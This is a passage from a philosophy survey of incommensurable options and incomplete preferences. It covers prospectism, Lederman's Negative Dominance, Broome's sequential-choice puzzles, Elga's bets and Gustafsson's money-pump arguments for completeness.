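P and Q differ only in which states yield A and C, so she is indifferent between them. She is likewise indifferent between Q and R, which differ only in which states yield B and C, and between R and S, which differ only in which states yield A and C. By transitivity, she is indifferent between P and S. These have the same outcome in state 3, so she can ignore that state. In the other states, P and S differ only by a swap of A and B. She is therefore coin-flip indifferent between A and B, although she did not compare them at any step.

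It follows that gamble 1 is no better or worse for her than its reverse, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The reverse beats gamble 2 whichever way the coin lands, because B is better than B− and A is better than A−. So she must prefer gamble 1.

A critic might say that the step about A and C assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the step concerns only fully comparable outcomes, and that anyone who denies it would have to give up almost all reasoning from chances. The Sure-Thing Principle is more disputed, because it conflicts with a common pattern of choices under risk that the economist Maurice Allais described. Still, anyone who wants to permit gamble 2 has to reject one of these principles, and none was designed with incommensurate outcomes in mind.

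### Doody's conflicts between principles

Ryan Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, thinks that the state-by-state view has to give up transitivity. He considers the Never Worse Principle, under which a person need not prefer one option to another if the other never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences and obeys this principle will violate transitivity, and so leave the chooser open to a money pump.

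Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents the original puzzle as a set of four constraints that no theory allowing incomplete preferences can satisfy together:

- Be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same outcomes with the same chances.
- Prefer a gamble that does better in every state.
- If you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, prefer X to Z.
- The Never Worse Principle.

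The reverse of gamble 1 produces the conflict, much as in the argument above. Doody doesn't find this result very troubling, because the best reason for accepting the first constraint is also a reason to reject the last. He therefore replaces those two with weaker-looking principles. "Never Worse, Likely Better" says that a person need not prefer one option to a second if the second never does worse than the first and has a more than even chance of doing better. "Orthogonal Equipoise" applies only when the outcomes of two gambles are comparable in every state. It says that a person should be indifferent between the gambles if the possible gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, balance.

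These still conflict, given transitivity and ordinary dominance. Doody's example uses holidays and small sums of money, but the lives show the same conflict. Suppose the chooser can take a reduced version of gamble 1, with both components of each life lowered by 0.03. Or she can roll a die, which gives her gamble 2 on a one and gamble 1 in full on any other number. Rolling brings a determinately better life five times in six and never a determinately worse one, so by Never Worse, Likely Better she need not prefer the reduced gamble. But the reduced gamble scores 5.97 on every weight and rolling scores 5.95, so prospectism requires her to take the reduced gamble. Doody derives the same kind of requirement from his other principles without assuming prospectism.

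He considers this a more serious objection to prospectism than the original puzzle. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody defends Hare's verdict on the boxes by asking what someone who left the dollar behind could say for her choice. She can't cite her chance of getting a particular prize, since the other box offers the same chance. Someone who rolls the die can say that she will probably avoid the payment.

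She can be answered by using the sharpenings. When the die lands on one, paying beats rolling by 0.27 on average over heads and tails, whatever the weight. A one in six chance of that is worth 0.045, while a five in six chance of saving 0.03 is worth 0.025. She overlooks the 0.045 because the advantage falls on heads for some weights and on tails for others, so it is not determinate in either state. This answer assumes that each weight is an acceptable standard of "better". If A and B− are simply on a par, there may be no advantage to count, and Doody's demand for an explanation is still unmet. He thinks the most promising responses are to give up either transitivity or the principle Never Worse, Likely Better.

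Peterson (2015) raises a different objection to prospectism in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, arguing that it lets people reach a worse outcome through a sequence of trades. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement to block this, based on the rankings from all the coherent completions taken together. The refinement also gives a better than even chance of picking the option that turns out to have the higher utility.

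This has a precedent in a problem of David Blackwell's, though it sounds impossible for someone with no preference. Someone sees one of two hidden numbers and has to guess whether it is the larger. If she picks a random third number and says "larger" only when the number she sees is above it, she will be right more than half the time, because she is always right when the third number falls between the two. Sweetened preferences have a similar structure. B may rank above both A and A−, between them, or below both, and A ranks above B in two of these three cases.

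Whether those odds should guide a choice depends on what the completions represent. If B has an unknown place in the ranking, a better than even chance of choosing well is worth having. But if every completion is equally acceptable, B has no unknown place to guess. The count also depends on how one describes the options. If B− replaces A−, the same method favours B over A.

### Gambles that are better than any of their prizes

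Gamble 1 has a prize, A, that is determinately better than one of gamble 2's prizes. The coin toss between A and B is determinately better than M even though neither A nor B is. Lederman builds a second puzzle on cases of this kind. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and wants more of both. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she can't decide whether to accept, and she has the same trouble with an offer of four marbles for two matchsticks. The puzzle is whether she should accept a coin toss between the two trades. The lives differ by the same amounts. A has four more units of enjoyment than M and two fewer of achievement, and B has four more of achievement and two fewer of enjoyment.

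Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance implies that Mira need not accept the coin toss. According to this principle, a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second, unless she cares about something besides the prizes, such as the thrill of gambling. If Mira violates the principle, her behaviour looks bizarre, because she cannot decide between her present holdings and the two trades, yet has a clear preference between her holdings and a coin toss that would give her one of those trades.

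Negative Dominance conflicts with two other plausible principles. Unidimensional Expectations concerns gambles whose prizes differ in only one respect. Someone who values that respect at a steady rate and doesn't mind risk should treat such a gamble as exactly as good as its average prize. Independence says that X is at least as good as Y if and only if mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with any third gamble leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. The conflict arises in five steps:

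1. A toss between (9, 5) and (1, 5) is as good as M, because only enjoyment varies and its average is 5.
2. A toss between (5, 9) and (5, 1) is as good as M for the same reason.
3. By Independence, an equal chance of each of these four lives is also as good as M.
4. Improve (1, 5) to (1, 9) and (5, 1) to (9, 1). The four-way gamble is now better than M.
5. A toss between (1, 9) and (5, 9) is as good as (3, 9), which is B, and a toss between (9, 5) and (9, 1) is as good as (9, 3), which is A. By Independence, the improved gamble is as good as a toss between A and B.

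So the toss is better than M, and Negative Dominance is false if neither A nor B is better than M. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the conflict remains even if extra units of a good gradually lose value or the person is averse to risk in one dimension. The proof requires two lives that are incommensurate with M, such as A and B, and a life between them that is commensurate with M, such as (6, 6). Lederman thinks anyone who treats the two components alike will find it hard to avoid accepting that there are such lives.

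Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance but drops Independence. It values a gamble at its average only when all its prizes are comparable with one another. A toss between (9, 9) and (3, 3) is then as good as (6, 6) and better than M. A toss between A and B has the same averages but need not be either. The theory forbids gamble 2 and lets the chooser keep M. Many people would find this the natural pair of verdicts.

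The state-by-state view can't be combined with this theory, because Lederman shows that the view conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without Independence. For example, one gamble gives (1, 5) on heads and (9, 5) on tails, and another gives (5, 3) on heads and (5, 9) on tails. Under Unidimensional Expectations, the first is as good as (5, 5) and the second is as good as (5, 6), so the second is better. But the prizes are incommensurate on heads and also on tails, so the state-by-state view permits choosing the first.

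Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance itself. They describe someone choosing between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a 50-50 gamble between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so it offers less money and less holiday on average than the certain job. She could reasonably prefer the certain job to the gamble even if she doesn't prefer it to either job the gamble might give her. The example is persuasive, though a supporter of Negative Dominance will say that it again treats averages as if someone received them.

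### Whether vagueness removes the conflict

Neither A nor B is determinately better than M, but on every sharpening at least one of them is better than M. So on any sharpening where the toss is better than M, one of its prizes is too. This case is therefore not a counterexample to Negative Dominance read as a claim about what is better. Only the version about what is determinately better fails, as one would expect given supervaluationism.

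Lederman sees the attraction of this reply. He thinks that someone who prefers the toss must generally care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, which is a strange requirement. But if betterness is complete and only indeterminate, she can care that the toss is determinately better, which "doesn't seem so bad". People who believe in hard gaps can't explain the preference this way. On Raz's view, it is false that A is better than M and false that B is better than M.

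Schoenfield doubts that replacing parity with indeterminacy would help with the charities, because if the donor knows that it is indeterminate which option is better, it is hard to see how it could be determinate that she must drive east. But the argument from LINK works only if she is certain that neither option would bring about more value, and on the vagueness view she can't be certain of that. In the version with the lives, if the coin lands heads, then on every weight except the one where they tie, either A or B− is better. She can be certain only that neither is determinately better, and someone who wants value has no obvious reason to count only determinate differences.

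The reply is less secure for M than for gamble 2, because it assumes more about the sharpenings. At a weight of 0.3, the toss offers an even chance of B, which is 2.2 points better than M, and A, which is 0.2 points worse. The toss is better only if the sharpening fixes the sizes of these differences and the chooser should go by the average. If sharpenings only ranked the lives, the toss might not be better on all of them. The case for gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires only the rankings, because gamble 1 with the sides of the coin swapped gives a better result than gamble 2 whichever way the coin lands. Lederman's own derivation of the claim that the toss is determinately better relies on technical conditions, and he says one of them still needs a defence.

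Prospectism's verdict on M also depends on which sharpenings there are. Doody notes that a list of which options beat which can leave out information that a set of rankings contains. If we know only that M is incommensurate with A and with B, we can complete the ranking by putting M above both. If prospectism used every such completion, it would permit choosing M over the toss. But no weighting of enjoyment and achievement puts M first, so the case against M depends on taking these weightings as the only sharpenings.

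Even then, Mira's behaviour is still odd if she follows maximality. She may choose M when A and B are also available, but not when the alternative is a toss between them. E-admissibility removes the oddity by forbidding M in both choices. Lederman objects to this solution much as Bradley does with the steak example, and a defender of the vagueness view can give the same reply, that on every sharpening at least one of A and B is better than M.

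## Sequences of permissible choices that end in a worse result

A person who makes several choices can follow a rule like maximality at every step and still finish with something determinately worse than she could have had. Broome illustrates this with Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay at home with a mother who badly needed him or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces.

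Broome adds a second day to the story. On the first day the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day that route has closed, but he can still leave by a more dangerous one, and he does. Staying is incommensurate with both journeys, so neither choice is determinately worse than the alternative. Yet he makes the dangerous journey when he could have made the safe one. If he had faced all three options at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen the dangerous journey.

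The same sequence can occur with the four lives, where B corresponds to the safe journey, A to staying and B− to the dangerous journey. The chooser gives up B for A, and then A for B−. Elson finds the same pattern in Katie's holidays. She may choose Florida over Churchill, and then give up Florida for a trip to Churchill that costs five kronor more than the first. He calls this value-pumping and admits that, like everyone else, he has no convincing theory of it. He notes that it also arises in other cases of vagueness, such as Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts money for each of many imperceptible increases in an electric current and ends up in agony.

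### Why hard gaps reveal no mistake

Broome considers cases where what a person ought to do depends only on which option is better. He assumes that when there are only two options, each is permissible unless the other is better. If the incommensurateness is hard, it is false that the safe journey is better than staying, and false that staying is better than the dangerous journey. Both of the student's choices are therefore definitely permissible, although he seems to have gone wrong somewhere.

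A defender of hard gaps might say that the student's intention to stay, or a commitment to his mother, binds him on the second day. Broome answers that the student may rationally reconsider his intention and need not have made a commitment.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz looks for the mistake in the student's preferences. On his view, one thing is better than another when it is fitting to prefer it. People may prefer either of two incommensurate things, but their preferences must not be circular. The student has to prefer the safe journey to the dangerous one, so he may not prefer the dangerous journey to staying while also preferring staying to the safe journey.

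Broome asks why circular preferences are impermissible. If it is because they lead people to trade their way to something worse, the student's case is another example of what needs explaining. Rabinowicz also suggests that preferring one thing to another means favouring it more strongly, and no one can favour each of three things more strongly than the next in a circle. On that view, the student never had circular preferences. He either acted against his preferences by accident or changed his mind overnight, and people are permitted to change their minds.

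Broome thinks these attempts fail because a hard gap lacks gradation, so the student has no more reason to stay on the second day than on the first. A defender of hard gaps could accept that the student was unlucky and did nothing wrong. Broome once took that view.

### A mistake that belongs to neither step

On the vagueness view, each sharpening gives a definite verdict on each swap. The table shows how the swaps change the chooser's score.

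| Swap | w = 0.3 | w = 0.49 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for A | −2.4 | −0.12 | +2.4 |
| A for B− | +2.06 | −0.18 | −2.66 |
| Total | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.26 |

Giving up B for A is wrong on every weight below 0.5, and giving up A for B− is wrong on every weight above about 0.475. Every acceptable weight makes at least one swap wrong, and weights between about 0.475 and 0.5 make both wrong. So it is determinately true that at least one swap is wrong, but neither swap is determinately wrong. Broome concludes that the student did something impermissible, and that there is normally no answer to which choice it was.

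Whatever the numbers, at least one of the two swaps is wrong on every sharpening. If there were a sharpening on which neither swap was wrong, A would be at least as good as B on it, and B− at least as good as A. B− would then be at least as good as B, but B is better than B− on every sharpening. This argument assumes that every sharpening ranks all three options against each other. If a sharpening left A unranked against both B and B−, neither swap would be wrong on it.

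Broome adds that permissibility comes in degrees. Choosing B− over A is permissible on fewer weights than choosing B over A, so the student should be more inclined to stay when the only way out is dangerous.

He also suggests that one of the student's two actual choices may be less permissible than the other. This is harder to establish for the lives, because the two swaps are permissible on different sets of weights and neither set contains the other. We have to compare the sizes of the sets, and the result depends on how we measure them. If every weight counts equally, giving up B for A is wrong on 50 per cent of the sharpenings and giving up A for B− on about 56 per cent. If every rate at which enjoyment converts into achievement counts equally, the figures are 30 and 75 per cent. If every rate at which achievement converts into enjoyment counts equally, they are 70 and 36 per cent.

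Broome's diagnosis also applies to people who lose nothing. Suppose someone swaps B for A and later swaps back, free of charge. On every weight except 0.5, one of these swaps is wrong. So the fault Broome finds is mostly that of choosing both ways between the same two lives. He can reply that this is correct, since opposite choices can't both be right unless the lives are equally good. But then his account doesn't explain what is especially bad about ending up with B−.

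### Whether the first choice forbids the second

If doing both things guarantees a mistake, it may seem that someone who has done one of them must not do the other. Elson argues for this in an unpublished paper that Broome discusses:

1. The student ought not both to stay when he could travel safely and then to give up staying for the dangerous journey.
2. He has stayed, and can no longer change that.
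3. If someone ought not to do two things together, and has irrevocably done one of them, he ought not to do the other.
4. So he ought not to take the dangerous journey.

Broome accepts the third step. He also grants the first for the sake of argument, but only while both choices are still open. To show that the first step can stop being true, he imagines that both journeys are definitely better than staying. Beforehand, the student still ought not to stay today and leave by the dangerous route tomorrow. But if he wrongly stays today, he ought to leave tomorrow, because that is the best he can still do. Likewise, someone who has foolishly given up B for C, the life at (2, 2), ought to take B− if she gets the chance.

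This example doesn't settle what happens when the options are incommensurate, but the sharpenings help show what she could gain or lose by taking B−. At a weight of 0.3, giving up B for A was a mistake and taking B− recovers most of the loss, whereas at 0.7 the switch was right and taking B− loses the gain. If Broome's assumption about choices between two options holds, it is indeterminate whether she may take B−, and her earlier choice makes no difference. If Elson's conclusion is right, she may not take B− even at the weights where it is the better of the two lives she can still have.

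Broome's reply is most convincing when the first choice was close to being definitely wrong. Someone might choose M over A, though that choice is right only on weights below one third, and later be able to swap M for A−, the soured version of A. A− is better than M on every weight above about 0.38, which is around four fifths of the range. She may regret choosing M and see the swap as a way to reverse that choice with only a small loss. It would be strange to forbid the swap because she could once have had A.

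However, the reply gives the student little guidance. On the second day he can work out that if he leaves, he will have acted wrongly at some point. But he may have already made the mistake, so he can't conclude from this that he should stay.

### Refusing a sure gain

A series of choices can also leave a person where she started when she could have had something determinately better. The best-known case is the pair of bets on rain that Rinard designed her rule to handle.

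| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$10 | +$15 |
| Second bet | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who knows from the start that both offers are coming. Her beliefs about rain stay the same throughout, and she cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Elga's main premise is that if she is perfectly rational, she will accept at least one bet. She need not accept both, because someone nearly certain of rain does better with the second bet alone.

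People with precise probabilities always meet this requirement, because no single probability makes refusing both bets the best choice. But if someone's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, it is natural to say that she may refuse either bet, and so may refuse both.

A similar case arises for welfare. Someone with life M, at (5, 5), can make two changes, one after the other. The first adds 1.5 units of enjoyment and removes 1 unit of achievement. The second adds 1.5 units of achievement and removes 1 unit of enjoyment.

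| Change | Effect on the score | An improvement when |
|---|---|---|
| More enjoyment | 1.5w − (1−w) = 2.5w − 1 | w is above 0.4 |
| More achievement | 1.5(1−w) − w = 1.5 − 2.5w | w is below 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | always |

Neither change is determinately an improvement, so she may decline each. But if she declines both, she stays at (5, 5) when she could have had (5.5, 5.5). At least one refusal is a mistake on every sharpening, and both are mistakes for weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

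Elga considers a rule that evaluates bets using the midpoint of the person's probability range, which would prevent her from refusing both bets. But if her range for rain is 10 to 80 per cent, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her. If her evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is hard to see how it could justify that price.

He also rejects rules that require her to accept the second bet because she refused the first. The second bet involves the same possible gains and losses whether or not anyone offered her the first, and she cares about nothing else. This argument applies only partly to the two changes. If she declines the first change, the second affects her score just as it would have alone. But Elga concludes that rational beliefs are precise, and the matching conclusion here would be that a rational person needs an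 exact exchange rate between enjoyment and achievement. On the vagueness view, no acceptable rate is more correct than another.

### Replies to Elga

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the person decides about the first bet and then about the second, and never chooses directly between taking both and taking neither. The principle that one should never choose a determinately worse option therefore doesn't rule out refusing both.

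Chandler also proves that someone who follows maximin won't refuse both bets if she can predict her later choice and takes it into account. The two changes to M show why. If she accepts more enjoyment, her worst score falls from 5 to 4.75. Accepting more achievement as well would then raise it to 5.5, so she knows she would accept that too. If she declines more enjoyment, accepting more achievement would lower her worst score to 4.75, so she knows she would decline both. Her first decision is in effect a choice between worst scores of 5.5 and 5, so she accepts both changes. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this point about the bets, but notes that maximin has surprising results elsewhere, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

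Looking ahead isn't enough under E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance, as Chandler also shows. These rules leave the later choice open, so the person can't work out what she will do. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse the second bet, and her set of probabilities includes certainty of rain and certainty of no rain. If rain is certain, refusing the first bet has an expected value of $7.50 and accepting it has an expected value of −$2.50, so she may refuse it. She may then refuse the second bet too, because it loses money if there is no rain.

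In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) objects to any reply that relies on people predicting their own choices. Someone with imprecise beliefs about whether it will rain might pay 45 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it does. With the same evidence and preferences, she could easily have refused. Her choice might depend on a whim or a coin toss, so she can't reliably predict it. A person who strictly followed maximin would be predictable, but Mahtani thinks she would lack the unstable behaviour typical of imprecise beliefs.

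*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) proposes a way to avoid this problem that works even if later choices are unpredictable. Under this rule, people should avoid an option that might lead to an unacceptable series of choices if another option guarantees an acceptable one. Refusing the first bet risks refusing both, while accepting it guarantees an acceptable result whatever the person does next. She must therefore accept the first bet but may accept or refuse the second. Sud thinks that refusing both bets is not irrational if the person doesn't know that the second is coming. Sud also shows that in more complicated series, with three or more bets to choose from at a time, the person may have no first choice that guarantees an acceptable result.

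This kind of reasoning requires the student to leave by the safe route today if he foresees that he will be able to take the dangerous route tomorrow. Leaving today guarantees him an acceptable result, whereas if he stays, he may be tempted to take the dangerous route. The drawback is that this rules out staying for good, which would be just as acceptable.

### Three kinds of loss

A person suffers a determinate loss when she ends with something determinately worse than what she had or could have kept, as when she goes from B to B−. She forgoes a determinate gain when she keeps what she has though she could have reached something determinately better, as when she declines both changes to M. Exploitation requires someone else to profit by arranging the offers. Nobody exploits Sartre's student, since the safe route closed on its own, and nobody profits from offering Elga's bets to a person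 who refuses them.

The rules covered so far allow different losses when a person applies them to each choice separately, without considering earlier or later choices.

| Rule | B for A, then A for B− | Declining both changes to M |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility, Liberal, Modest | Permits both swaps | Permits both refusals |
| Rinard's rule, Conservative | Leaves each swap indeterminate | Leaves each refusal indeterminate |
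| Averaging with equal weights | Forbids A for B− | Forbids both refusals |
| Minimax regret | Forbids A for B− | Forbids both refusals |
| Maximin, Levi's rule | Forbids A for B− | Requires both refusals |

Rinard's rule doesn't forbid any single step, but it makes each pair of steps determinately impermissible. Williams's rule, Randomize, gives every outcome some chance. If all the weights count equally and the person makes a fresh random choice each time, she goes from B to B− about 22 per cent of the time and declines both changes about 6 per cent of the time.

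Maximin prevents determinate losses but can give up determinate gains. Someone who follows it never accepts a lower worst score, so no series of swaps can take her from B to B−. But she also rejects each change to M when she considers it alone, because it lowers her worst score, even though the two changes together would raise it. Averaging avoids this problem because changes in the average score add up, so if two changes together raise it, at least one of them must raise it alone. The drawback is that averaging treats A and B as equally good.

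Minimax regret does well here only because the lives' scores change at a steady rate as the weight on enjoyment rises. Suppose there are three sharpenings, on which option X scores 3, 3 and 3, Y scores 6, 1 and 1, and Z scores 3.5, 4 and 1.5. In pairwise choices, minimax regret requires swapping X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X. It still requires the last swap if X's score has dropped by 0.1 on every sharpening. Someone who starts with X must then end up with a determinately worse version of it, whereas maximality and E-admissibility permit this result but don't require it.

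A trader could exploit this by offering someone A for B, then B− for A, then A− for B−, and keeping the enjoyment and achievement that she loses along the way. Peterson objects that prospectism permits a sure loss even when the person foresees it. He notes that other writers call this kind of money pump "non-forcing", unlike the traditional "forcing" kind. Since the person may refuse any of the trades, the trader can't count on her to accept them all. This may reassure those who think that a rational person should never actually suffer such a loss, but it won't satisfy those who think that rationality should not even permit it. Johan Gustafsson has used a money pump to argue that rational preferences have no gaps.

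## The money-pump argument against leaving options unranked

A money-pump argument is weak if it depends on a person happening to accept every offer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this and tries to build a pump that a person with gaps in her preferences cannot rationally refuse. He aims to show that rationality requires completeness, which means that for any two options, a person likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.

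Replacing every case of indifference with a gap would not make a person with consistent preferences easier to exploit, so gaps must differ from indifference in practice for the argument to matter. Gustafsson therefore treats a gap as surviving a slight worsening of one option, as in the small-improvement test. He also assumes that it would survive if the other option were slightly worsened instead. The lives fit this description if the chooser prefers one life to another only when it is determinately better. She then has gaps between A and B, between A and B−, and between B and A−, the soured version of A.

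### A loss that nothing forces

The Single-Souring Money Pump has two steps. The chooser starts with A and can keep it for good or trade it for B. If she trades, she can then keep B or trade it for A−. She knows about both offers from the start. If she accepts both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A, much as Sartre's student does.

She has a gap at each step, so neither trade seems irrational. But she may stop at B, having only traded A for B, which may neither profit the trader nor harm her. Gustafsson and Espinoza introduced the terms "forcing" and "non-forcing" for money pumps in 2010. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality permits her to go along at every step but at some step doesn't require it.

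Gustafsson needs a forcing pump because his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only to preferences that would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Under the principle, such preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely she is to meet a trader who would put her in that one. But someone with preferential gaps can go through the Single-Souring pump without losing anything, so the principle does not yet show that her gaps are irrational.

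### From a bad sequence to a bad first trade

Gustafsson next argues that the first trade is already irrational. He starts from the Principle of Unexploitability, which applies when someone knows which offers are coming and could keep X by refusing them all. Under this principle, if she prefers X to a soured version of it, she must not follow a plan that ends with the soured version.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational. It suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, which applies to single choices and not to a whole series. If so, someone who is exploited through a series of individually acceptable trades has not acted irrationally. *On money pumps* shows that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. A duty to avoid exploitation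 would therefore not be enough to establish completeness, and Gustafsson's argument has to rely heavily on his other premises.

One premise of the argument, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, applies even when there is no trader. According to this premise, if someone knows that she can either have X or go on to a choice between Y and a soured (worse) version of X, she violates some requirement of rationality if she goes on and takes the soured X. Gustafsson can't defend this by claiming that it is always irrational to end with less than one could have had. Suppose a trader offers someone ever larger sums, without end, and takes everything back if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more, but she need not be irrational. The premise therefore has to rest on a judgement about two-step cases. Gustafsson cites Broome for it, but a defender of hard gaps can still say that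 Sartre's student was only unlucky.

Rational Decomposition says that if a person's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, and she makes a series of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, at least one of those choices is irrational. Gustafsson argues that a person can't make a whole series of choices at once, so a requirement that she doesn't violate at any particular moment could not keep her from making the bad series.

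Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample in which the chooser is undecided between two complete rankings, B > A > A− and A > A− > B. The first ranking supports trading A for B, and the second supports trading B for A−. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A−, which is worse than A on both rankings. Gustafsson replies that the counterexample works only if she ignores the second offer when she considers the first. Rabinowicz could add that she is wrongly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson then returns to his original point that a fault in the series of trades gives her no guidance at any moment.

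Guidance might still come from a reason against a policy, even without a reason against any of the options. *Choosing how to choose* argues that, under certain conditions, people who follow maximality and have precise beliefs about which choices they will face should not adopt a policy of picking at random among the options that maximality permits. They would do better to coordinate their choices. Gustafsson could answer that a person who adopts the random policy still goes wrong at a particular moment, when she adopts it. But his argument requires her to go wrong at one of the two trades, and she may have adopted the policy at some other time.

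Under Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the chooser can still reach. By the second step, she can no longer get A. She has no preference between B and A−, so taking A− is not irrational, and having once had A doesn't change that. Anyone who thinks that earlier choices or plans can constrain later choices will reject this premise. Gustafsson grants that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans unless they preferred to abandon them.

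The last premise, Future-Choice Independence, is that neither the rationality of the first trade nor the person's beliefs and preferences at the time depend on what she in fact does afterwards. Her expectations about what she will do may still matter. The obvious objection is that the first trade is harmless if she goes on to keep B and a mistake if she goes on to take A−. Gustafsson (2016) held this view himself in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, but he now finds it implausible that a later event could settle whether an earlier choice was rational. The earlier view has the awkward result that the chooser could not know whether her first trade was rational until she had made her second choice.

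Gustafsson combines the premises as follows:

1. Suppose the chooser takes the first trade and her beliefs and preferences are rational. Consider what would be true if she then took A−.
2. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the two trades together would violate a requirement of rationality.
3. By Future-Choice Independence, her beliefs and preferences would still be rational. So by Rational Decomposition, at least one trade would be irrational.
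4. By Decision-Tree Separability, it would not be the second trade, because she doesn't prefer B to A−.
5. It would therefore be the first trade. By Future-Choice Independence, the first trade is irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

He calls the resulting requirement Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies to a person who knows she can either take X or go on to choose between Y and a soured X. She must take X unless she prefers Y to the soured X.

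### Declining the last trade

Many people will reply that the chooser can trade A for B and then decline A−. She may even be certain that she will decline it, perhaps because she always keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. In that case, she seems to have no reason to guard against accepting A−.

Gustafsson answers that his premises don't depend on how likely she thinks she is to take A−, so they are no less plausible when she is certain to decline it. He suspects that the objection assumes it would be irrational for her to break her own rule at the second step, and that assumption contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. But she can predict from her habits that she will keep B, just as people predict which way they will walk home, without thinking it would be irrational to do otherwise. If the precaution still seems pointless, that is a reason to doubt at least one of the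 premises, even if it isn't obvious which.

He also has a more direct argument for caution. Trading A for B can lead to A−, which she likes less than A, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A.

This treats a gap too much like a tie. If A and B were equally good, even a tiny risk of ending with A− would be a reason to keep A. But when there is a gap, making one option slightly worse need not settle which is better, so a small risk of its becoming slightly worse shouldn't settle it either. Someone torn between law and music may still be torn after hearing that musicians are slightly more likely to have their pay cut. The weights give an idea of how large the risk can be before it settles the choice. At a weight of 0.3, A scores 4.8, B scores 7.2 and A− scores 4.54. Trading A for B is then better on average unless the chance of going on to take A− is above about 90 per cent. Someone who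 accepts prospectism may therefore make the trade at any lower risk. The claim that the trade has no upside begs the question against her, because it counts only the outcomes she already prefers to A.

*There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that the conclusions of arguments of this kind are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. One assumption crucial to the case against gaps is probably false.

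### The Precaution Money Pump

If the chooser accepts the precaution, she keeps A and the Single-Souring pump fails. Gustafsson then considers a version in which she can't avoid risk at the first step. She must proceed to either a choice between B and A− or a choice between A and B−, and in either one she might take the soured life. This scheme isn't reliable either, because the trader may again end up giving her B for A.

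The trader can solve this problem with the Precaution Money Pump, which uses the chooser's precaution against her. It needs one more life, A−−, which is A soured twice, at (8.2, 2.6). The chooser starts with A. The trader makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the chooser accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | A− | She gets the second offer |
| Second | A−− | She gets the third offer |
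| Third | B | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | B− | She keeps A |

She can keep A by declining all four offers. Gustafsson argues, working backwards from the last offer, that she must nevertheless accept the first:

1. At the fourth offer, she has a gap between A and B−, so she might take either.
2. At the third, she can have B or go on to a choice between A and B−. She doesn't prefer A to B−, which is a soured B, so the precaution requires her to take B.
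3. At the second, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B. She has a gap between them and might take either.
4. At the first, she can have A− or go on to a choice between A−− and B. She doesn't prefer B to A−−, which is a soured A−, so the precaution requires her to take A−.

This pump is forcing. The agent ends with A− when she could have kept A for free, so by Preferential Invulnerability the gaps in her preferences are irrational. If small differences in money don't close the gaps, a trader can add rounds to the beginning until the agent has to pay a large sum to avoid the remaining rounds.

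One might object that, if the backward reasoning is right, the chooser can reach the later offers only by irrationally declining the first, so it is unclear why she should expect to choose rationally once there. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction. If the chooser could reach all four offers without an irrational choice, she would be rational at each of them, and declining the third would then be irrational. So she can't reach the fourth offer without an irrational choice. Repeating this reasoning for the third and second offers leaves accepting the first as the only rational choice.

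The precaution makes a person pay when she could otherwise decline four times and lose nothing. A critic can take this as evidence against the precaution and keep the gaps. Gustafsson could answer that the precaution never makes someone with complete and transitive preferences pay. For it to apply at both the third offer and the first, she would have to like B− at least as much as A, and A−− at least as much as B. She can't do both, since she prefers B to B− and A to A−−. So the precaution makes someone pay only if her preferences have gaps. Someone who finds gaps more plausible than the premises behind the precaution can still give up one of those premises.

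### Complete but indeterminate preferences

All of this assumes that the chooser's preferences are incomplete, rather than complete but indeterminate. In his 2016 paper, Gustafsson argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but succeeds if they must be complete and can only be indeterminate. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they also like X at least as much as Z.

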